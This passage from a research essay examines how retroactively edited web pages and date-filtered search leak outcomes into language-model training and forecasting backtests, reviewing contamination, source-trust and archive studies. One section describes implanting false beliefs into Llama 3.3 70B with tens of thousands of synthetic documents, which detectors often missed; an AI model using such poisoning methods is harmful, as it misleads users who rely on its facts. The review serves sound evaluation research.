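Here w is the strength of the memory, from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The pull reduces the Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w). If the honest forecast for the merger was 30% and w is 0.5, the new forecast is 65%, and the Brier score drops from 0.49 to about 0.12. A memory of strength 0.5 therefore gives the model three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. The formula matched most of the experimental results but overestimated the benefit on the hardest questions.

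The experiment used LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters, on a model that had already finished its main training. Other models may respond differently. Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed Hubble, a set of models whose developers had inserted test questions into the main training data a known number of times. One copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40.

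The same researchers tested commercial models, whose training data is undisclosed, by looking for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff. They found a drop of 0.078 on the Brier scale for GPT-5.5 and no significant leakage in five other models, although their tests could miss effects smaller than about 0.05.

If a single document is enough to improve a forecast slightly, a few pages edited after a training set's cutoff date could contaminate the set. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) warns of a similar risk for models trained only on early text, where scanned documents with the wrong date can let in later information.

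### Altering documents and retraining

In *Rewriting History: A Recipe for Interventional Analyses*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed some of the documents in OLMo 2's main training data, then repeated that part of the training from a saved copy of the model. They could do this because OLMo 2's developers have published copies saved during training and the exact data the model was trained on next.

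The researchers began with simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. For facts the model had learned during one stretch of training, they replaced the documents in that stretch that mentioned both names in the fact. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always choosing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning, but this meant changing 17% to 44% of the documents. Moving documents with both names earlier in training made the model learn the facts sooner. Other facts were barely affected, so the effects seem specific to the targeted facts.

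Removing documents with both names had only a partial effect, so deleting the pages that state a fact may not be enough to remove hindsight. Models also learn from text that refers to the fact less directly, and from earlier training.

Another of their experiments is closer to changing a date, because it altered only a few words per document. OLMo 2 was better at working out whom a pronoun referred to when the person's gender fitted the stereotype of the profession. The researchers swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned these professions, and the bias shrank. A small edit repeated across many documents can therefore change what a model learns. Repeating the training on identical data gave slightly different results, so the researchers ran each version three to five times.

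### An experiment on retroactive edits

None of these experiments isolates the effect of retroactive edits, and no published study appears to have done so. Zhang and Stadie planted outcomes but did not put false dates on them. Nadkarni and colleagues altered facts and pronouns but not dates. Jia used false dates, but only in prompts.

A direct test would keep the text the same and change only the dates. Researchers could invent several hundred events, such as mergers between fictitious companies, so that a model would have no other source of information about them. They would then train several copies of a model on the same early forecasts, outcome reports and passages written in hindsight. In one copy's training data, the hindsight passages would be on pages dated after each event, and in another's, on pages dated before it. A third copy's data could also use the earlier dates but label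 each passage with a line such as "Added 10 November 2024", to test whether labels help models as they help readers.

All the copies should be equally good at saying whether a merger went through. The important questions would be when people first knew about it and how likely observers in March thought it was. Any difference between the copies on these questions, beyond the normal variation between repeated runs, would come from the dates. A separate version of the experiment could replace the original forecast with the edited one, since many real edits destroy the old text.

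The share of edited pages should start near the calculation's 0.5% and rise from there, and the edits should range from obvious anachronisms to a changed percentage. If the copies gave the same answers throughout, models would be discounting false dates, and the remaining problem would be ordinary knowledge of outcomes. If only the changed percentages affected the answers, better detection of anachronisms would help little. OLMo 2 would be a practical starting point, but a larger model might be better at detecting when a page does not fit its date, so the result would need checking at several model sizes.

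## What models learn about who was right

Someone who believes that the blogger gave the merger an 80% chance in March has reason to take the blogger's next forecast seriously. A language model could likewise learn to treat a source's new claims as true because the source's earlier claims agreed with other text. Experiments with artificial data show that models can learn this, but none of them involved edited forecasts. In direct tests, a source's reliability has surprisingly little influence on current models.

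### A track record without its misses

Suppose a forecaster makes 20 yes-or-no predictions and gets 10 right, which is no better than tossing a coin. A reader who knows nothing about the forecaster might start with a uniform prior, treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After seeing k correct predictions out of n, the reader's estimate is

estimated accuracy = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The forecaster can improve this estimate by deleting eight of the ten misses or by rewriting them as correct predictions.

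| What the reader sees | Correct | Total | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Eight misses deleted | 10 | 12 | 0.79 |
| Eight misses rewritten | 18 | 20 | 0.86 |

An honest rival who got 14 of 20 right would have an estimate of 0.68, so either kind of editing puts the worse forecaster ahead. Rewriting also makes the reader more confident, because it lowers the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.10 for the full record to 0.07.

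A reader who knows that only a fifth of misses survive can correct the estimate. Dividing the two visible misses by 0.2 gives ten original misses, so the forecaster got about 10 of 20 right, which brings the estimate back to 0.50. The same correction works for the rewritten record, where it implies that eight of the 18 apparent successes are false, though it doesn't identify them.

The survival rate is usually unknown because deletion hides how many predictions there were, as in the World Cup case. A wrong guess can change the estimate a lot. If the reader of the shortened record assumes that half of the misses survive, the estimate is 0.69, but if the reader assumes a tenth, it is 0.34. Even the right rate gives a rough answer when so few misses remain. If three had survived by chance instead of two, the corrected estimate would be 0.41.

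### How trust could develop during training

A model trained on many reports that the merger went through will more easily predict the text of a page that called the merger likely than the text of one that called it unlikely. This alone is not trust, since a model learns little from text it already predicts well. Trust could develop if learning what a source says also helps the model predict other documents, because the model would then do better by learning more from that source. A blogger whose page matches every outcome would seem to be such a source, more so than an honest forecaster who was often wrong.

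Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether models learn this way. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on questions and answers about the aliases. They also included statements linking each alias to a person in the training data, and marked each statement with one of two random strings of letters. Statements with one string always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did.

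The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions. All the statements were true, but the model then answered questions about an alias better if its statements had the reliable string. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. In a variation, the reliable string marked true statements, and the unreliable string false ones, only 95% of the time. The model absorbed false statements from the mostly reliable source more than true ones from the mostly unreliable source. A model could therefore absorb more of a source's false claims if the source has an undeserved reputation for reliability.

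When the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better with a string it had never seen before than with the reliable one. This doesn't fit well with the other results, and the researchers could not explain it. The model may have mainly learned to give less weight to the bad source. When they combined the two rounds of training, the model did better with the reliable string than with the new one.

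The effect grew with model size, which suggests that it could matter more in today's much larger models. But it weakened with larger batches (the examples processed before each update to the model), and large-scale training uses very large batches. Each string also marked about 1,000 aliases in the first round, and the model went through that data 20 times, so it had far more evidence to learn from than a forecaster with 20 predictions would provide.

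### Agreement with the majority

*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the case of an edited page, because the model came to favor sources that agreed with other text. The researchers invented 1,000 people and trained LLaMA2-7B on conflicting biographies of them, some of which began with the name of an invented newspaper. For one set of people, they added unattributed biographies that mostly supported one group of newspapers. For another set, each person had one biography from each group, and no other text supported either version.

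When support in the first set was equal, the model had almost no preference between the newspapers in the second. As the balance moved towards nine to one, it increasingly preferred the facts given by the group that had agreed with the majority. The same happened when the sources were early and late issues of one publication, identified only by volume numbers below or above 1,000. A model might therefore learn to trust what a source published in one period more than what it published in another.

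The model's internal representations distinguished the two groups of newspapers when the newspaper's name came before the biography, but not when it came after. So a blogger's name at the foot of a post might have less effect than one at the top, and no effect if text extraction removes it.

The model's existing preferences were easy to change. Without any supporting biographies, it favoured facts written in the style of a newspaper over those in the style of a novel 63.9% of the time. Equal support for both styles erased the preference, and nine-to-one support for the novel style reversed it. Li, Cao and colleagues further trained an existing model on artificial data, so they did not test whether preferences form this way during the original training.

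*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes, more generally, that models infer groups of truthful and untruthful authors from features their writing shares. In support, the paper reports that training a model on some facts made it more truthful about unrelated topics. If this is right, a false track record could also lead models to treat other authors who write like the forecaster as more truthful.

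Models do not necessarily learn to prefer true text over false text that conflicts with it. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, where 50% would mean no preference. When the errors all followed one false rule, the figure was 48.8%, and the small shortfall came from differences in length. Consistent errors do not always remove the preference for the truth, however, since correct solutions were still favored over those that followed another false rule, which altered only the first multiplication.

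Edited forecasts are consistent in a similar way, since the edits all bring them closer to what happened. Krestnikov's result suggests that a model would not automatically filter them out. However, he tested models on mathematical rules, which are not much like predictions, and his largest models had about 3 billion parameters.

### Web addresses as training data

A model can learn about a source only if its training text identifies that source. Some researchers add each page's web address to the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the address before each document for the first 90% of training and omits it for the last 10%, so that the finished model works without it.

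*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with web addresses did as well on nine tasks after 60 billion tokens as a standard model did after 100 billion. Adding quality scores or topic labels instead gave no speed-up. The address evidently gives the model useful information, but this could be about a site's style as easily as its reliability. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial grammars, found that such metadata can make a model worse on short prompts and better on long ones.

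### Implanted beliefs

Researchers can make a model treat a false statement as true by training it on invented documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this to Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false facts, usually one at a time. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model typically began to accept a fact after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

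The model used most of the implanted beliefs in related tasks and usually held to them when a second model argued against them for four turns. Absurd claims, such as a false law of gravity, were less robust. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on a smaller model's internal activity to separate true statements from implanted falsehoods. The classifiers failed on all the invented events from after the model's knowledge cutoff, and on three of five from before it. A changed percentage on a blog is more like these plausible events than like a false law of physics.

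The same study provides some of the best evidence against the idea that models learn to trust some sources more than others. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, fictional ones or none at all, and the strength of the resulting beliefs did not change. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the beliefs somewhat. How clearly the documents stated the fact and how consistent it was with the rest of the invented story mattered much more than whom they cited.

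This result suggests that repetition and consistency are enough to implant a claim without a trusted author. It contradicts the experiments with tags and newspapers less directly than it seems to. The invented documents about each fact all agreed, so the model did not have to choose between sources during this training. A source's reputation might still matter when two documents conflict.

### Trust in today's models

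Models learn something about the reputation of well-known sources. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), three models rated news sites, and their ratings matched experts' labels over 90% of the time for sites of high or low credibility. The models may have learned this from how accurate the sites were, or from other people's descriptions of them. If they learned it from descriptions, an edited archive would have less influence, unless the people writing the descriptions had relied on it.

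A model can know a source's reputation without using it. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told each model that a named news site had given a particular answer, and asked again. In nearly 670,000 trials, how much a model changed its answer barely correlated with the site's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). Newer and larger models were no better at favouring reliable sites.

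When the researchers asked the models to rate each site first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with expert scores. The models' answers also depended more on their own ratings than on the experts', with a correlation of 0.46 between a model's rating of a site and the change in the answer. The models could therefore identify which sites to trust with moderate accuracy, but needed prompting to use this information.

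Other experiments show stronger effects when the difference between sources is obvious. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts from invented sources. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals or social media accounts. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference.

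A stated track record can strongly affect some models' answers. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) describes a source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, then attributes a wrong answer to it. The 50% and 90% figures happen to match the forecaster's full record and the rewritten one. Google's Gemma followed the wrong answer 8.8% of the time when the source was described as 50% accurate and 58.6% of the time at 90%. Claude's rates were 2.1% and 20.3%, while GPT-5.4's changed little. Giving more weight to a source with a better record is reasonable, so the danger comes from the record being false.

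These tests all measure how a model uses a source in its prompt, which may differ from what it learns in training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that under push-back, models abandoned beliefs set through a prompt more easily than beliefs from training on 10,000 documents per fact.

### Surviving copies of the original forecast

A newspaper may have quoted the blogger's original 30% forecast in March, or an earlier crawl may have saved it. The edited page would then agree with reports of the merger but conflict with other records of the forecast. Which version the model learns probably depends on how often each appears. When 60% of the solutions in Krestnikov's data followed the false rule, the model preferred those solutions in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it preferred them in 90%. A widely quoted forecaster would find it harder to rewrite their record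 than an obscure blogger whose page is the only source.

In tests by Ashkinaze and colleagues, GPT-5 was better at recognizing claims that would improve its answer (a correlation of 0.22) than at favouring reliable sites (0.03). But judging claims by their content instead of their source offers little protection against hindsight. A model that knows the merger went through may even find the edited figure of 80% more plausible than the original 30%.

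A forecaster's reputation should matter most when the model cannot judge the prediction itself, as with events that have not happened yet. Researchers could test this by inventing two forecasters with equally poor records, editing one forecaster's wrong predictions to look correct, and training a model on both sets of pages along with reports of the outcomes. They would then ask the model which forecaster to believe about a new event. If it favoured the one whose pages were edited, they could add independent reports of the original predictions to the training data and measure how many are needed to remove the preference.

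## How edited pages inflate tests of AI forecasters

An AI forecaster with a search tool can find the blogger's edited post while working on a question, even if the post was never in its training data. Suppose a developer wants to know how well a system would have predicted the merger on 1 June 2024. The developer chooses a model whose knowledge ends before that date, limits the search tool to older pages, and compares the forecast with what happened. The search tool returns the blogger's post because its claimed date is 3 March, and the system reads that an observer gave the merger an 80% chance. The system will probably raise its own forecast, and the developer will wrongly attribute the improvement to forecasting skill when it came from the blogger's hindsight.

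Developers use backtests like this because real forecasts take weeks or months to score. A backtest gives a result at once, and the developer can repeat it on the same questions after every change to the system. Forecasting systems do a lot of research before they answer, so a test without search would be unrealistic, but unrestricted search would ruin the test by revealing the outcomes. *Backtesting with LLMs*, by the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the example of New York's November 2025 mayoral election. A system that looks up Mamdani's campaign today will find that he won.

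Even when a search is limited to pages dated before the election, the results can name the winner. The search engine filters by the date it has assigned to a web address, but the forecasting system then downloads whatever that address shows now, including any edits made since.

### What a date filter lets through

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues describe clear cases where date-limited searches failed. For instance, they searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", a Japanese organization, and limited the results to January through September 2024. One result had a claimed date of 14 January but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the prize committee announced in October.

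In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common such failures are. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They ran the queries on Google with the "before:" filter set to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. Their July 2026 version adds the same test on DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

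OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then read each page, together with the question and its answer, and scored any later information from 0 to 4. A page scored 0 if it had no later information or only irrelevant details, such as "Copyright 2024".

| Score | What the later information does | Google: questions with at least one page at this score or above | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concerns the topic but does not help with the answer | 98.5% | 98.2% |
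| 2 | Gives a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | Gives a major clue or settles part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | Reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

To check the model's scores, two people scored 134 documents. The model's scores matched theirs exactly 76% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as one category, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. For identifying pages that reveal the answer, the model had an F1 score of 0.82 out of a maximum of 1. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

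That is good agreement for individual pages, but the percentages of questions are more sensitive to the judge's errors. With 100 pages per question, a judge that wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 200 would flag 39% of the questions that had no such page. A check on 134 documents cannot rule out an error rate that low. Other features of the study make the figures too low. The judge read only selected passages of long pages, and it could recognize later information only if the text contained a trace of it. The blogger's post mentions nothing that happened after March, so it would probably score 0.

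Older questions had more leaks. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions that opened in 2021 contained some later information, relevant or not, compared with 27% for 2025. The figures for DuckDuckGo were similar. This is probably because pages had more time to change after the older dates, although the questions also differed from year to year. A backtest that covers several years would therefore inflate a system's score most on its oldest questions.

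### Four routes for later information

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways later information can get past the filter, but only some involve editing the page's own text.

The simplest kind of edit is an update. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The filter let through a database of North Korean missile launches that first appeared in 2017 but now covers launches up to 2023. The publisher did nothing wrong by updating it, since readers expect such a database to be current.

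Sidebars can also leak later information. For the same question, the filter returned an article from 2016 whose main text had never been edited, but a list of related articles on the page included a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023, which revealed the answer.

Some pages display the wrong date. A question from November 2021 asked whether another country would join NATO before 2024. One search result had a "last updated" date of 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland joined in 2023. This example is the closest to the blogger's post, because new text appears under an old date. A developer who checked both the search engine's date and the page's own date would still have accepted the page.

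Finally, a page can reveal an answer by omitting something. For a question from October 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filter returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a model could infer that none had happened. Its web address contains the date June 2025, which suggests the page did not exist in 2021 and the search engine misdated it.

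The 71% for Google measures how often date filters fail. The study does not report how many leaks came by each route, so the share of those failures due to edited text is unknown.

### The effect on forecasting scores

To measure how much leaking pages help, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training data ended. They gave it different sets of the pages Google had returned.

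| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Score 0 | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

About five strongly leaking pages cut the mean score by more than half, while clean pages made almost no difference. On a typical question, the forecast was 30 percentage points from the outcome without any pages and 12 points away with the strongly leaking ones. Even with pages that revealed the answer, the forecasts were not perfect, perhaps because the prompt included a statement that nothing had yet satisfied the question's criteria.

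These figures do not show the average effect on a backtest, because the researchers chose the 93 questions because Google had returned at least one page revealing the answer. Only 41% of questions in the audit had such a page. The researchers also never gave the model all the pages for a question together, as a real search might. As a rough guide, if the improvement of 0.134 applied to 41% of questions and the rest gained nothing, the average improvement would be 0.055.

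The real effect could be larger, because many of the remaining questions had pages with major clues. It could also be smaller, because a system may not open the pages that reveal the answer. If it opened ten of a question's 100 pages at random, it would have about a one in four chance of opening one of the 2.6 that do.

The clean and leaking sets also differed in ways other than leakage. A model may find five relevant pages easier to use than 73 loosely related ones, even if none of them leaks. Pages that their owners keep up to date may also have been among the most informative at the time. If so, removing them left the model with worse evidence than a forecaster had then.

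*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring an average effect, because its questions were not selected for leaks. Four models answered the same 300 questions without search, with search results limited only by date, and with an extra filter that removed results mentioning anything later than the permitted date. Both search conditions used the same saved results. Scores are out of 100, and random guessing would get 34.

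| Model | No search | Date limit only | Date limit and content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45 | 72 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 73 | 58 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42 | 73 | 61 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41 | 72 | 59 |

Search seemed to add 27 to 32 points when the researchers limited results only by date, but 40% to 61% of that gain disappeared when they also filtered the content. The smallest drop, 12.65 points, was larger than the 11-point range among the 27 model configurations in the main test, so comparing one system's date-limited score with another's filtered score would reveal very little about which was better.

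The drop probably overstates the effect of leaks. The content filter removed almost 60% of the results, including schedules and predictions about later dates that a forecaster could legitimately have read. The test allowed pages dated up to the day before each question's recorded resolution, so forecasts made further in advance might give a different result.

### Rankings that reflect later events

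A search can leak information even if every page it returns is old and unaltered. Paleka and colleagues credit the writer Gwern Branwen with the idea that today's search engine may rank an old page highly because the page became important later. Suppose that in May 2024 ten bloggers expected the merger and ninety did not. After the merger went through, other sites might link to the ten, and some of the ninety might delete their posts. A search limited to May 2024 could then make it look as if most bloggers had expected the merger.

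Some search results fit this idea. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic. A search for "Yamal", limited to pages from the first half of 2022, returned a discussion of the footballer Lamine Yamal among the top five results, when he was 14 and known mainly to visitors of a Barcelona fan forum. A search for "October 7" before 2022 returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although Hamas did not attack Israel on that date until 2023. A comparison search for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, did not bring up the battle.

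These examples are suggestive but not conclusive. The virology institute might have ranked well in 2018 too, and nobody outside the search companies can rerun that year's search engine to check. The researchers chose a few striking searches and did not measure how much such rankings improve forecasts.

If the effect is real, no filter that checks pages one at a time can remove it. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with a simple formula based on the words they contain, or with language software from before the forecast date. Either method would probably find pages that are less useful than those from a modern search engine, which makes the test less realistic in another way.

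### Filtering live search results

Some developers keep using live search but have a second model check each result before the forecaster reads it. This gives the forecaster access to far more of the web than a stored collection would and lets the developer choose the questions after the fact.

The checking model should not know the answer. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that filters the summaries in Google's results and the full pages that a forecaster opens. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), that system's filter reads the question and the known outcome. In one case, it withheld a prediction of award nominations that had appeared two days before the announcement, because the prediction turned out to be right. A forecaster at the time could have read that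 page, so removing it makes the test unfairly hard.

The filter in OracleProto receives only the search result and the permitted date. To see what it missed, Ma and colleagues had GPT 6.1 Sol examine 10,000 results that had passed. It flagged 137 (1.37%) as stating a fact from after the permitted date. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 unflagged results. Up to about 0.3% of the unflagged results could still contain leaks, given the sample size, so the true total could be nearer 1.7%. A forecaster in this test typically read about seven filtered results per question. If leaks were spread evenly, the forecaster would have read at least one leaking page for roughly one forecast in ten.

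Filters also remove pages they should keep. For a question about the 2026 Hugo Awards for science fiction, the filter removed a page from September 2025 because it misclassified that date as later than the limit of April 2026. And a filter cannot help if the limit is wrong. The dataset recorded 8 June 2026 as the resolution date for a question about the Monaco Grand Prix, and the models could read pages dated up to 7 June. A news report had already named the top three drivers on 7 June, and one configuration of GPT-5.3 Codex found it and answered correctly in all three attempts.

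Discarding leaking pages can also introduce bias, as Paleka and colleagues point out. Suppose a news site reported in April 2024 that regulators were likely to block a merger, then rewrote the article in November after they approved it. A forecaster in June would have read the April version and might have lowered its estimate. In the backtest, the filter detects the November text and drops the article, so the system never sees the misleading evidence and appears more skilful than it would have been in June. If the April version had correctly predicted approval, dropping it would make the system look worse. Nobody can tell which error is more common without seeing the original pages.

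The blogger's edited forecast would probably pass all of these filters, since it contains no sign of later events.

### Frozen collections of pages

The other main approach is to copy the pages before the outcome is known and let the forecaster search only the copies. Later edits, however subtle, cannot affect the test. Because the capture date limits what the forecaster can see, the test doesn't depend on the dates shown on the pages.

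Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025), in *Bench to the Future*, built a collection of this kind at FutureSearch, with tens of thousands of web pages for each question. They report that results from the frozen pages were comparable to results from forecasts made with the live internet on questions that were still open. This check is important because every system would score too low if the collection lacked the most useful pages.

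The second edition, described in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), is much larger, with 1,417 questions from October 2025 and an average of about 10,100 stored pages per question. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of the four leading models compared, at 0.131, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.143, GPT-5.4 at 0.151 and Grok 4.20 at 0.165. The gap between the best and worst scores is smaller than the rough estimate of 0.055 for the average effect of leaks in a date-filtered search, so a few leaking pages could change the ranking.

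A forecaster that searches stored pages can find only what the developers thought to collect. Opus 4.6 made eight attempts at each of 200 questions chosen for their difficulty, and on 89 of them all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Liptay and colleagues could not tell whether the stored pages lacked the crucial information, the questions were too hard, or the outcomes were unlikely. Pages may also be captured after a question opens. For a question about a strike at Nigerian universities between 15 October and the end of December, the model could read news from 21 October. That is fair when comparing models that all have the same pages, but not when comparing them with people who answered on 15 October.

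The ranking problem remains if a live search engine orders the frozen pages. Wang and colleagues criticize FutureSearch's system for this, because it runs each query through Google and then removes every result that is not in its collection of frozen pages. The pages are old, but their order reflects Google's current information. The system's developers acknowledge this possible leak.

Collections also go out of date as new models learn about the events during training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025 when it answered these questions. FutureSearch has to plan a replacement in advance, because it must gather 10,000 to 20,000 pages per question while the outcome is still unknown. Scores for the third edition have been available since the summer of 2026, and FutureSearch's own best system leads the company's table with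 0.116. That table covers 2,386 questions, whereas Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a set of 1,907. The set has apparently changed between versions, so each score needs to be reported with its version.

Using a general news archive avoids some of this planning, because someone else has already collected the pages. *FutureSim* (2026) uses 7.36 million articles from Common Crawl's news collection and releases them day by day to a forecaster that has no web access. It releases each article by its publication date, so if a publisher revised an article before it was crawled, the revised text could appear under too early a date.

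Wang and colleagues use capture dates instead. Their test, FABENCH, has 287 questions, posed as of 1 July 2026. Its archive contains about 20.1 million copies of news pages that Common Crawl saved before that date, and the last revision of each of 684 Wikipedia articles from before that date. A simple word-matching formula ranks the pages using only the archive's contents, so later events cannot influence their order.

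FABENCH also offers a live web search with a content filter. Eight models forecast the same questions with the archive and with the filtered web, and all eight did slightly better with the web, by 0.003 to 0.012 on the Brier scale. The archive cannot contain later edits, so large leaks through the web search should have produced a bigger gap. Some of the small gap probably comes from legitimate evidence, since the web helped most on technology, health and culture, where company and industry pages matter and are scarce in a news archive. This is encouraging for careful filtering, but the models were answering only a few months after 1 July, so pages had less time to change than in a backtest that goes back several years.

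### An archive of Reddit posts

Discussion sites are another source of dated text. For *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built an archive of about 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 Reddit communities, covering January 2024 to January 2026. They tested models on 216 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The archive returns only posts created before the forecast date, and the model cannot change this limit.

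Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine open models tested. Qwen3-32B's score, for example, improved from 0.234 to 0.179. Search did more harm than good on entertainment questions, many of which asked whether a particular song would reach number one. Most songs do not, and models without search usually predicted that correctly, but models with search treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence that a song would.

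Ye and colleagues chose their questions in a way that makes search look more useful than it is. They kept only questions for which the archive strongly supported the outcome that later occurred, so searching it was bound to help. On an ordinary question, a search would more often find nothing or find evidence for the wrong outcome. Their results fit this explanation, since accuracy improved mainly on questions where the forecaster found strong evidence.

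It is less clear whether the archive is safe from edits. Ye and colleagues write that the monthly files hold posts as "captured at posting time" and do not change if someone later edits or deletes a post. But they removed every document with a voting score below 5 and every post with fewer than three comments. A post has no comments when it first appears, so at least the comment counts must come from later. If the text was also copied later, an edit made in between would appear under the post's original creation time, like the blogger's 80%.

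The paper does not report how long the delay was, but it probably matters little for these results. Most of the questions had a forecast date of 31 January 2026, the last day of the archive, and the median gap between the forecast date and the close of betting was 23 days. An edit could have revealed the outcome only if the copy was made weeks late. The risk would be greater for questions with forecast dates in the middle of the archive, or if somebody used the archive to judge which Reddit users had been right. Publishing the time of capture beside the time of creation would show how long the delay was.

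The choice of questions can give away answers even when web pages are perfectly preserved. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because otherwise the question would still be open. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary. A developer can avoid this by using only questions that would have been settled by the time of the test, whatever the answer.

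### Questions that are still open

The surest way to keep outcomes out of the search results is to ask about events that have not happened yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) does this with a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions. An AI forecaster can search the live web freely because no page can report the outcome yet. The forecaster may still read edited pages, including a blogger's record of past predictions that was edited to look better, but a person forecasting on the same day would see the same pages.

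A developer who tests on future events may have to wait months to learn whether a change helped, and cannot repeat the test under the same conditions afterwards. FutureSearch argues that this leads teams to release whatever looked good in development and wait for the scores. Each round also has different questions, so scores may improve from one round to the next only because the events were easier to predict.

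Live tests also allow shortcuts. Many of their questions come from betting and forecasting sites, so a system can do well by copying the current odds. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a system improves on the human forecast rather than whether it matches that forecast.

Backtests are unlikely to disappear, but the period they can cover is shrinking. Companies now release models sooner after their training data ends and replace them faster, so there are fewer resolved questions whose answers a current model hasn't already learned. A shorter period gives publishers less time to edit pages, but it also limits the test to short-term forecasts.

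A developer could backtest a system on a frozen collection for everyday work and enter the same system in a live test every few months. If it does much better in the backtest, possible reasons include leaks and easier questions. Running a simple reference system without search in both tests would help separate the two. Easier questions in the backtest should raise both systems' scores, while a leak through the stored pages would help only the system that reads them.

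## What web archives can and cannot prove

A frozen collection of pages helps only if somebody built it before the event. Web archives copy pages continually, before anyone knows which ones will matter, so they often hold the only evidence of what a page contained before an edit. But an archive may have no copy from the relevant period, and anyone who relies on its copies has to trust its operator.

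### How an archive stores and replays a page

The Internet Archive, the American non-profit library behind the Wayback Machine, has copied web pages since 1996. Like Common Crawl, it saves the server's response with the time of capture. According to *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* (2026), readers can also submit a page with a tool called Save Page Now.

Most web pages consist of many files. The main file usually contains the text and the addresses of images, style sheets and scripts, which the crawler has to fetch separately. To replay a page, the archive rewrites those addresses to point to archived copies, then sends the main file to the reader's browser. The address of a Wayback Machine copy includes its capture time. For example, 20041209190926 means 19:09:26 on 9 December 2004.

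Herbert Van de Sompel, Michael Nelson and Robert Sanderson published the Memento standard in 2013. It gives software a common way to request old copies of web pages. A program sends a page's ordinary address and the desired date, and the archive directs it to a suitable copy and gives that copy's capture date. The program can also request a list of all the copies. Many archives support the standard, so one program can search several of them.

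The standard does not define which copy is the most suitable. A common rule, according to *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence*, is to choose the copy closest to the requested date, even if it was made later. Suppose an archive copied the blogger's forecast on 1 April 2024, when it was 30%, and on 1 December, when it was 80%. Under this rule, a program that requests the page as of 15 August will get the December copy, because it is 108 days away and the April copy is 136 days away. The program will therefore get a forecast of 80%, although the live page still showed 30% in August.

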